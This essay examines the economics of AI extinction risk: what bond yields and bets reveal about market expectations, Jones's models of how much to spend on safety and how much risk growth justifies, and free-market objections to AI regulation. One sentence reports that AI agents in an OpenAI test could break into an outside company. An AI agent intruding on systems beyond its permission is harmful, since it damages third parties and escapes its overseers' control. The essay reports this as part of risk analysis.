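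Cowen suspects that worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they think things won't be that bad. This may be true of some, but most Californian homeowners don't buy earthquake insurance either, though few of them doubt that earthquakes happen there. At least one worrier has also made the kind of bet Cowen wants. According to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who think bonds are the right place to look, Paul Christiano has written that he was betting against 30-year American government bonds.

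### What a price can show

A ticket that pays $1 million if everybody dies is worth nothing, whether the chance of that is 1 percent or 90 percent, so its price can't measure the risk. Comparing the prices of ordinary investments doesn't help much either. Suppose two bonds that pay out in ten years sell for $80 and $60. If investors come to believe there is a 10 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect, they will pay only $72 and $54, and the first bond will still cost a third more than the second. Similarly, comparing Nvidia's share price with a supermarket's can show whether investors expect AI to make money, but it reveals very little about whether they expect to survive.

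Both bonds do fall in price compared with money today. An investor who pays $72 instead of $80 for the same future payment earns a higher interest rate. Chow and two colleagues therefore proposed in January 2023 that interest rates could reveal whether markets expect AI to transform or end the world. Cowen presented their argument in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) and called all three favourite thinkers of his.

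### The interest-rate test

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In the standard textbook model, it is roughly

impatience + yearly chance of extinction + risk aversion × growth.

Impatience is the extra return people want for waiting, even when nothing else will change. To show the effect of extinction risk, Chow and colleagues imagine a 50 percent chance that everyone dies next year. Someone who borrows $10 at no interest would then repay only $5 on average. Everyone would want to borrow, and the interest rate would have to reach 100 percent before the average repayment equaled the $10 borrowed.

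Expected growth has a similar effect. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save now, so lenders can charge higher interest. Risk aversion measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. At a value of 1, someone who becomes 10 percent richer values an extra dollar about 10 percent less. Risk aversion also matters when a society decides how much danger to accept for the sake of growth.

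The table assumes impatience of 1 percent and risk aversion of 1.

| Growth per year | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 7% | 0% | 8% |

A rate of 8 percent could mean that investors fear extinction or that they expect a boom. In a fuller version of Chow and colleagues' model, AI arrives at an uncertain date and either ends the world or raises growth to 30 percent. Changing the chance that it ends the world from zero to 100 percent raised the predicted 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. A low rate is more informative because, in this model, it is evidence against both outcomes.

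### Real yields in late 2026

The real yield on ten-year American government bonds was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), close to the 3 percent that the formula gives for ordinary growth and no danger. The match is partly luck, because the model usually predicts rates that are too high. For example, Chow and colleagues' version gave 2.8 percent for a world without transformative AI when the actual 30-year yield was 1.6 percent.

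The recent rise in real yields is harder to dismiss. In November 2025, the U.S. Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 1.843 percent (*Treasury Auction Results*, 2025). A year later the yield was 2.903 percent, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to the German article *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, showed that the rise in ten-year rates since February came mostly from real rates rather than expected inflation.

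The 30-year real yield had reached 3.19 percent by late November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), about 1.6 points above its level at the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points, and a 45 percent chance adds about three, so the rise could mean that investors are slowly coming to expect transformative AI. But real yields also rose by two points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, tighter monetary policy and the war in Ukraine were much more plausible causes of that rise than AI. The first two causes were present again in 2026, when inflation was 3.8 percent in October and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December.

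Yields this low are hard to reconcile with the most extreme forecasts. James Miller's estimate implies a 60 to 90 percent chance of doom, which would add three to eight percentage points to the 30-year rate if the risk were spread evenly over 30 years. Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 points.

But a 10 percent chance of extinction over 30 years adds only about a third of a percentage point to interest rates, too little to distinguish from the effects of inflation, government borrowing and the Federal Reserve. The test is useful for checking forecasts of a fast and nearly certain upheaval, but provides very little evidence about a smaller risk spread over decades.

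Investors also have little reason to look for that smaller risk. A hedge fund that discovered a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction could profit by betting against bonds only if other investors found out before the extinction happened. The fund's owners could still save less and spend more, but a few people doing this would barely change interest rates. Chow and colleagues accept that markets may be wrong. If markets are wrong, people worried about AI could borrow at low interest rates and spend the money on AI safety, which would make sense even if other investors never recognized the risk.

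### Can good or bad news lower interest rates?

The link between growth and interest rates has decent support. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, found it in inflation-linked bonds and in surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. For extinction risk, they had to rely on how individuals behave when their own life expectancy changes. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how bond markets would treat a danger to everyone.

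Disasters that leave survivors have the opposite effect. People who fear being poor save more, which lowers interest rates. The visible crises that Cowen expects on the way to extinction could therefore hide the effect of extinction risk. Great uncertainty about growth can also lower rates. Suppose investors expect growth to average 4 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With risk aversion of 1, this uncertainty lowers the rate by two percentage points, back to 3 percent, the same as for steady growth of 2 percent.

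Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. Trammell has made the related point that if AI keeps inventing products people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they get, and they will keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this but note that extinction risk would still raise rates. So if Trammell is right, low rates are still evidence against extinction, but not against an economic boom.

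The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions about interest rates with different models. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI, and households that are richer when AI arrives control more of it. That expectation raises interest rates substantially. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his later paper, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The formula above would give a rate of 12 percent. In that later model, the gains can go mainly to owners of risky assets, while the people whose savings set the price of safe bonds expect to have less.

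### What happens when a lab releases a model

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates change around AI news. The July 2026 version covers US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. The simple formula implies that if investors expect AI to bring either a boom or extinction, yields should rise when AI improves faster than expected.

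Yields fell instead, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks after the release. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates gave a result as extreme only about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. Over 30 days on each side, the figure was 13 percent, which is too high to rule out chance.

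They then split the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases, and the drop in yields was concentrated around those releases. Randomly chosen dates produced a drop that large less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent of the time in the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13 releases.

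In a simple model, the market reaction to an average release implies that investors lowered either their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The extreme outcome could be extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters. Both interpretations are hard to believe. If the first were right and the effects added up, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's growth. Under the second, it would be odd for investors to feel safer from extinction each time AI progressed faster than forecasters had expected.

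Other explanations, including Maresca's later model, don't require investors to be pessimistic about growth. Another is that AI's gains go to wealthy households, which save much of the money in safe bonds. The economists Howard Kung and James Paron, who contributed to The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose a third, that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer. Insurance against an American default should then have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. They also mention a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), in which yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around those of open-weight ones. That would fit Maresca's account if open models spread the gains more widely.

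The study is fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show clearly what they expect from it. One reason for caution is that neither the American stock market nor Nvidia's share price moved much around the same dates, even though Nvidia's shares should be among the first to react to AI news. The sample also ends before the sharp rise in real yields in 2026.

### Betting on the end of the world

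Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can bet on it if she is paid in advance, since she couldn't collect afterward. Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth then. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

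The bet is in effect a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if he is right. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

What the bet reveals about Yudkowsky's beliefs depends on the interest rate he could have gotten elsewhere. If a bank would have lent him the same money at 2 percent after inflation, he would have owed it $129 in 2030, so Caplan's offer was worth taking only if he put the chance of doom by then above 35 percent. If the bank charged 5 percent, a 6 percent chance was enough. Yudkowsky also had a non-financial motive, which was to use Caplan's record of never losing a public bet to help the world survive.

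Greg Colbourn took the same bet in 2026, receiving $250 up front and owing $500 in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He is paying at least 19 percent annual interest after inflation, which is strong evidence that he means what he says. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bigger bet he had already accepted. His opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports, and Colbourn must pay back €20,000 plus inflation if he or an heir is alive at the end of 2027.

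Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. Borrowing is a better test than put options in one respect, because it benefits a pessimist even if the end comes without warning. But lenders limit how much a pessimist can borrow. Caplan has accepted his opponents' unsecured promises to repay him in years when they may not expect to need money, whereas a bank would want a house as security. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 30 percent and spends the loan would, by her own estimate, still have a 70 percent chance of losing the house.

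Bets on an economic boom are easier to settle because both sides expect to be alive when they come due. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. His side would break even on average if the chance of that were 20 percent. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on whether AI will have dramatic effects, good or bad, by 2044. Like the interest-rate test, that bet shows whether someone expects an upheaval, but not whether they expect a good or bad one.

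## How much risk is faster growth worth?

Market prices can at best show how much danger investors expect. A society also has to decide how much danger to accept, and economists usually start from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death.

### The price of a small risk

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use a similar figure when they write safety rules.

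The economist Justin Wolfers compared the cost of airbags with the value of the lives they save in the September 2026 Platypus Economics column *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million a life. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion, far more than the airbags cost.

Wolfers was introducing the work of Charles Jones, whose paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) applies the same calculation to extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per American (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to limit a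 mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

The calculation goes beyond the evidence, because estimates of the value of a statistical life come from choices people make about tiny risks. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a risk of one in 100,000 may not have $100,000 to avoid a risk of one in 100. Jones's full model accounts for this by assuming that each additional dollar people give up reduces their well-being by more than the last.

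### How much to spend on safety

Jones imagines a typical person who can spend part of her income for ten years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of that period. In his baseline case, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. She should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to her than another dollar of consumption.

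| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| She also values one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP removed 80 percent of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend would fall to 12.5 percent, because reducing the risk would take less money. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

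These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. It cuts the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. The draft appears to count the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one year's. With all ten years counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

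Large spending is then justified only if the risk is bigger or the spending is more effective. With the same correction, the best share of GDP to spend in the model is 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent if it is 10 percent. Both risks match median estimates in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, where the median was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. If the risk is 1 percent but spending a tenth of a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, the best share is about 2 percent.

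Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give an exact number but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." This more modest claim is easier to defend because the first few billion dollars probably pay for the most useful research, while the model's formula spreads the effect of spending quite evenly over trillions. In *Behind Every Number is a Person* (2026), Wolfers settled on 1 percent of GDP a year, more than $300 billion, and called it conservative. His figure comes from Jones's paper, so it also depends on how much safety the money can buy.

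Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if people don't care about distant generations. They think democratic governments can't justify the spending by appealing to those generations' welfare, because that argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* objected that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, about 1/2,000 of the value Jones uses. That is a good reason to give to those charities, but the same reasoning would rule out spending on airbags, because the money could save more lives through charity. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to protect themselves, and most people don't spend their money where it saves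 the most lives.

### How much danger to accept

Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), considers whether to use a dangerous AI at all. In the simpler of its two models, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and society chooses how long to run the AI.

If another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption but carries a 1 percent chance that everyone dies, it is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio starts at about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, and eventually they should stop taking the risk.

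When they should stop depends on risk aversion, the same measure as in the interest-rate formula. If a person's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her at a risk aversion of 1, a quarter as much at 2, and an eighth as much at 3. At 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. At 2, it has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance. At 3, the chance is 2 percent. If AI's yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, nobody at any of these levels should start.

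In the second model, everyone faces the danger once, when AI arrives. Jones measures wellbeing with the function

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*),

where *c* is consumption, *γ* is risk aversion and *ū* is a constant that makes life worth more than death, which counts as zero. If today's consumption is 1, wellbeing at a risk aversion of 2 is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today, 6.9 with ten times the consumption, and never more than 7. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting when ordinary growth without AI would be 2 percent.

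| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption unlimited at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies little risk at a risk aversion of 2. Such wealth would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, which would justify a one in seven chance of losing everything if people would otherwise stay at 6. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the acceptable risk is one in 14.

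Better medicine changes the answer because there is no ceiling on the value of staying alive. Jones assumes that AI cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also discounts the future by 1 percent a year, which makes a life worth about 50 discounted years at the old death rate and 67 at the new one. A 25 percent chance of extinction brings the 67 back down to 50, so people break even at about that level of risk before counting any extra consumption.

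In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), Noah Smith asks why anyone would build a product that might kill everyone. He can think of two reasons, that somebody else will build it anyway or that it might make its builders immortal. Jones's numbers give the second reason some support. Smith reports that Sam Altman once put the risk of extinction at 2 percent, while Dario Amodei has given a 25 percent chance that AI dooms humanity or that things go very badly. At a risk aversion of 2, Altman's figure is acceptable for the sake of growth alone, but Amodei's is acceptable only if AI also lets people live far longer.

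The ceiling on wellbeing may be too low if AI keeps inventing new kinds of goods, as Trammell argued about interest rates. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, describes a paper in which he and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild. He was the richest man in the world in the 1830s and died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. If AI invents many such things, growth justifies more risk than the middle rows of the table imply. However, the benefit of antibiotics in this example is longer life, which the last column already includes.

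Growth may also turn out slower than the 10 percent Jones assumed. Jones argued in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026 that tasks AI can't yet do will hold the economy back for decades, and that growth could exceed 5 percent a year once AI has automated nearly all of them. At 5 percent growth, the acceptable risk for a risk aversion of 2 falls from 4.9 to about 3.2 percent.

### Waiting to learn

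In Jones's second model, society must choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), add the option of waiting to learn how dangerous a technology is. They find that society should adopt it slowly at first, then faster as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous can be better than adopting it now, even when adopting it now would be worthwhile. Suppose a technology is worth $100 billion, including $5 billion in the first year, but has a 10 percent chance of doing $200 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth $100 billion minus $20 billion in expected damage, or $80 billion on average. If society waits a year to learn whether the danger is real, and adopts the technology only if it is safe, it has a 90 percent chance of getting the remaining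 $95 billion, which is worth $85.5 billion on average.

The result reverses if people can undo the damage. Suppose they could switch off a harmful technology after a year, with only $10 billion of damage. Adopting it immediately would then be worth $89.5 billion. John Cochrane's advice to deal with problems when they occur suits this kind of technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find, surprisingly, that it may be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves productivity faster. They assume that the damage from misuse grows with the technology's productivity. Society can adopt it first in the uses where a mistake would do the least damage.

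The example assumes that people learn about the danger without using the technology. If they learn mostly from use, they learn little by waiting. OpenAI ran a limited number of agents in a test and discovered that they could break into an outside company. Such a test is closer to gradual adoption than to full adoption or none.

### What a delay costs

Wolfers discussed the cost of slowing down in Platypus Economics' *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, published five days after his first column. He said Americans should get more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, because the money invested so far amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth. He weighed that loss against human existence, with stakes in the quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each does give $80 quadrillion, so a 1 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of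 $800 trillion. Using a lower value for people in poorer countries would greatly reduce that figure, but it would still be far larger than the investors' losses.

Slowing down AI would hurt investors, but the greater loss would be the delay to cures and economic growth. Free-market economists would count that loss, which is also very large.

Under Jones's assumptions, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.6 percentage points. If AI would halve the death rate, a year without it gives each person an extra 0.5 percent chance of dying, which amounts to about 40 million deaths worldwide. Losing a year of fast growth matters less. At a risk aversion of 2, it is about as bad as a 0.15 percent chance of extinction. The pause therefore has to remove about two thirds of an initial risk of 1 percent, but only 6 percent of an initial risk of 10 percent.

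The assumption about medicine is optimistic. AI won't halve the death rate as soon as a lab releases a model, because new drugs need trials and hospitals are slow to adopt new methods. The estimate also gives little weight to future generations. Delaying a cure kills some people who are alive now, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so anyone who cares about those generations should be willing to accept a pause for a smaller reduction in risk.

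Jones finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. With very little discounting, it rises above 90 percent if AI halves the death rate, because so many future people would live longer. This result comes from comparing AI now with never having AI. If people can have the same medical advances a few years later at lower risk, they have no reason to accept anything like 90 percent. Jones concedes that it may be best to wait until safety work can reduce the risk no further. The economist Tom Houlden added such a pause in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, along with growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

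Labs can also do more safety research without delaying advances in capability. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers where a lab should get the extra computing power. Taking it from capability research delays every later advance, while taking it from customers leaves the dates unchanged but gives them less service in the meantime. The more customers stand to gain when the lab reaches its goal, the stronger the case for taking compute from them now rather than making them wait. In Gan's calibration, safety research using customers' compute reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures rest on assumed risks, as in his earlier model, but they suggest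 that lost cures are a stronger argument against pauses than against devoting more compute to safety.

### The risks of staying poor

A world without advanced AI isn't safe either. Suppose pandemics, wars and everything else carry a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year, and AI would cut this to 0.1 percent. Over a century, the chance of extinction is about 18 percent without AI and about 9.5 percent with it, before counting the danger from AI itself. People would be safer with AI as long as its own one-time risk of extinction was below about 9.5 percent.

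This is a good argument against giving up AI forever, but a much weaker one against a short delay. With the same numbers, waiting ten years adds only about one percentage point of risk. AI may also make engineered pandemics and wars more likely, in which case the argument fails.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Trammell go further. As Jones explains, they suggest that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to face great danger but not rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth might then reduce the total risk by getting people through this period sooner. This helps if each year at today's level of technology carries some risk. But speed makes things worse if, as race models assume, the danger comes from building the next system before anyone knows how to control it.

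### Made-up numbers

Jones says the yearly risks in his simple model are "completely made up", which gives a free-market economist good reason to be suspicious. At a risk aversion of 1, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, and nobody can tell which of the two risks is correct. People can invent other dangers too, and if a guess of 1 percent justified spending several percent of GDP, a dozen such guesses would justify spending a large part of it. Bryan Caplan's challenge to people who fear one disaster and dismiss the rest applies here.

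But even people who refuse to guess the risk are in effect betting on whether it is below the acceptable level when they favor going ahead or stopping. For a single gamble like the one in Jones's second model, only the average of the possible risks matters. A person who thinks the danger is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent should treat it as 5 percent, which is very close to the most risk that growth alone would justify at a risk aversion of 2.

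The calculations are useful mainly for showing which disagreements matter. If risk aversion is 2 or more, the results differ little whether AI produces 10 percent growth or unlimited wealth. They depend heavily on whether AI will greatly extend lives and on how effective safety spending is. Economists who want to settle the argument should probably spend less time on growth forecasts and more on those two questions.

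### Who takes the gamble?

Jones's models have one decision-maker who cares about everybody equally. A firm that keeps part of the gains and bears only its own share of a disaster will accept more danger than that decision-maker would. Jones thinks that AI labs' choices impose huge costs on others and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. In slides for a talk, he also raised the possibility that entrepreneurs are not very risk averse (Jones 2025). If their coefficient of risk aversion is close to 1 and most people's is close to 2, founders could sincerely accept seven times the risk their customers would.

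The risk people would accept also depends on their income. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half times her annual consumption. She would accept a 2 percent yearly risk in return for 10 percent growth, a trade the average American would refuse. Jones therefore expects the poor to be more willing to accept risk, provided they share in the growth. If the gains go to the owners of AI and poor people's incomes grow no faster than before, they should accept no extra risk for the sake of growth, though they might still accept some for better medicine.

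Wolfers expects most of the gains in an unregulated market to go to whoever owns the scarce inputs. He doesn't think people have to accept this, because "a market creates an equilibrium, not a moral judgement". A free-market economist could answer that poor people have usually gained a great deal from growth, even when they didn't own the assets that produced it. This argument is weaker if AI makes their work worth less.

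Jones now has a stake in the decision. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 and is a paid employee of Anthropic, though he wrote both papers before the move. He ends the paper on safety spending by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. His model can't show whether governments would spend it well, because it assumes a planner who already knows how much safety each dollar buys.

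## Would government steering do better than the market?

Unlike Jones's planner, no real government knows how much safety each dollar buys. Free-market economists therefore compare the market with governments as they are, with limited information and under pressure from lobbyists. John Cochrane thinks government would do worse than the market.

### Cochrane's case

In his 2024 essay "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", Cochrane writes that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political effects of a new technology, from movable type to the airliner and social media. The blog post *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024) highlights his example of Gutenberg's press, which helped Luther spread what the Catholic Church considered misinformation and was followed by a century of disastrous war. The Church censored what it could, but nobody at the time foresaw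 the consequences.

Daron Acemoglu has argued that leaving new technology to entrepreneurs is risky because it disrupts complex societies in unforeseen ways. Cochrane draws the opposite conclusion in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*. He argues that if nobody can foresee the consequences, regulators can't do anything about them either. He would rely on competition, the rule of law, and institutions that "detect and remedy problems as they occur".

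He also thinks fear has done harm. His examples, which Sooran quotes in *Cochrane's Law*, are that China gave up ocean voyages in 1430, Europe all but banned genetically modified food, and regulators crippled nuclear power in the 1970s over small doses of radiation, which made climate change worse. On the Cato Institute podcast, he added that people had also wanted governments to act in advance on the population bomb and the exhaustion of natural resources.

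Nuclear power is his best example, since coal has killed far more people than reactors have. Others are weaker. He says rice enriched with vitamin A has saved the eyesight of millions, but farmers had hardly planted any when he wrote. The list also leaves out warnings that proved right. The physician Alice Hamilton warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison the public. The American government let companies sell it anyway, and didn't ban it for road cars until 1996.

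Cochrane doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without ending air travel. Congress did start requiring licences for pilots and aircraft in 1926, after years of crashes and with the manufacturers' support. But a plane crash kills a few hundred people at most and leaves wreckage to study, which might not be true of an AI disaster. Cochrane also accuses people who worry about AI of "narrow-focus bias", because he thinks nuclear war, pandemics and the decay of American institutions look more dangerous. He may be right, but ranking these risks requires probabilities, and he doesn't give any in the essay.

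Cochrane's objection to prior approval is harder to answer. A chatbot is a means of communication, and a regulator who must approve one can ask it anything. He expects the regulator to first ask who really won the 2020 election. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* similarly predicts that regulators would steer AI's answers on partisan topics such as vaccines. Cochrane cites *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over federal officials who pressed social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected the suit in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful.

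A narrow test would be less dangerous, because an official allowed to ask only whether a model can help design a pathogen would have no authority to ask about elections. But anyone who can delay a product worth billions can use that power to make other demands, and American officials already have some of this power without a licensing law. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune attributed OpenAI's delay to the model's capabilities, not to politics. Both cases still conflict with Cochrane's call for "a government of rights, not of permissions", because the companies needed the government's permission to offer their models freely.

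### What can a regulator know?

Cochrane's remark that planners never have the information that prices convey comes from Friedrich Hayek, who used the example of tin in 1945. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why it became scarce. No planner could tell each manufacturer how much tin to save, because that depends on facts only the manufacturers know.

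An official who wanted AI to complement workers would need the same sort of knowledge about thousands of occupations. A program that drafts contracts might replace a junior lawyer in one town and let a clinic in another offer legal advice for the first time. AEI's *Regulating AI*, an interview with the policy researcher Bronwyn Howell, objects that precautionary guardrails rest on the assumption that regulators know which harms to look for.

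Hayek's argument for the market is weaker when the danger falls on strangers. The price of tin can reflect its scarcity because manufacturers buy tin, but nobody buys or sells the risk that a lab's agents will break into someone else's servers, so no price reflects that risk. The lab may still know more about the danger than an official does, but it has less reason to act on what it knows.

Tyler Cowen went furthest in arguing that no one can foresee where AI will lead, in a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post called "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history". He pointed out that no one could foresee the effects of printing or fossil fuels when they were new. In his view, people who reason their way to expecting extinction overestimate how predictable the future is, because every specific outcome is unlikely. He favored going ahead with AI, and asked whether waiting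 would only mean facing the same problem with China playing a larger part.

The blogger Scott Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy, because not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect that things will be fine. An outcome can also be predictable when the steps leading to it aren't. Someone who can't predict a single move of a chess game between a beginner and a grandmaster can still be fairly sure the grandmaster will win. People disagree about whether AI resembles the grandmaster, and Cowen's history of printing doesn't settle the question.

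### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used Sunday closing laws for American liquor stores to explain why some regulations last. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more on Sundays. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

The venture capital firm a16z published an essay in 2023 with a section headed "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has its own reasons to prefer light rules. Cochrane thinks the labs' motives are easy to guess. A lab that has put $100 billion into a model, he said on the Cato podcast, owns something that has a half-life of about six months and makes no profit, so it least wants a newcomer to build on its idea. Rules can keep the newcomer out because they cost large and small firms similar amounts. A requirement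 that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of OpenAI's revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the accusation against Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for regulation since 2023. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but doesn't want Amodei to design it. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei complains about and is preparing to go public.

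They may be right about the motive, but the bootleggers' profits didn't show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. A more useful question is who would find a rule hard to meet. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so most start-ups escape them. Requiring a licence for every published model, by contrast, would weigh most on developers who give their models away, and they compete with the big labs on price.

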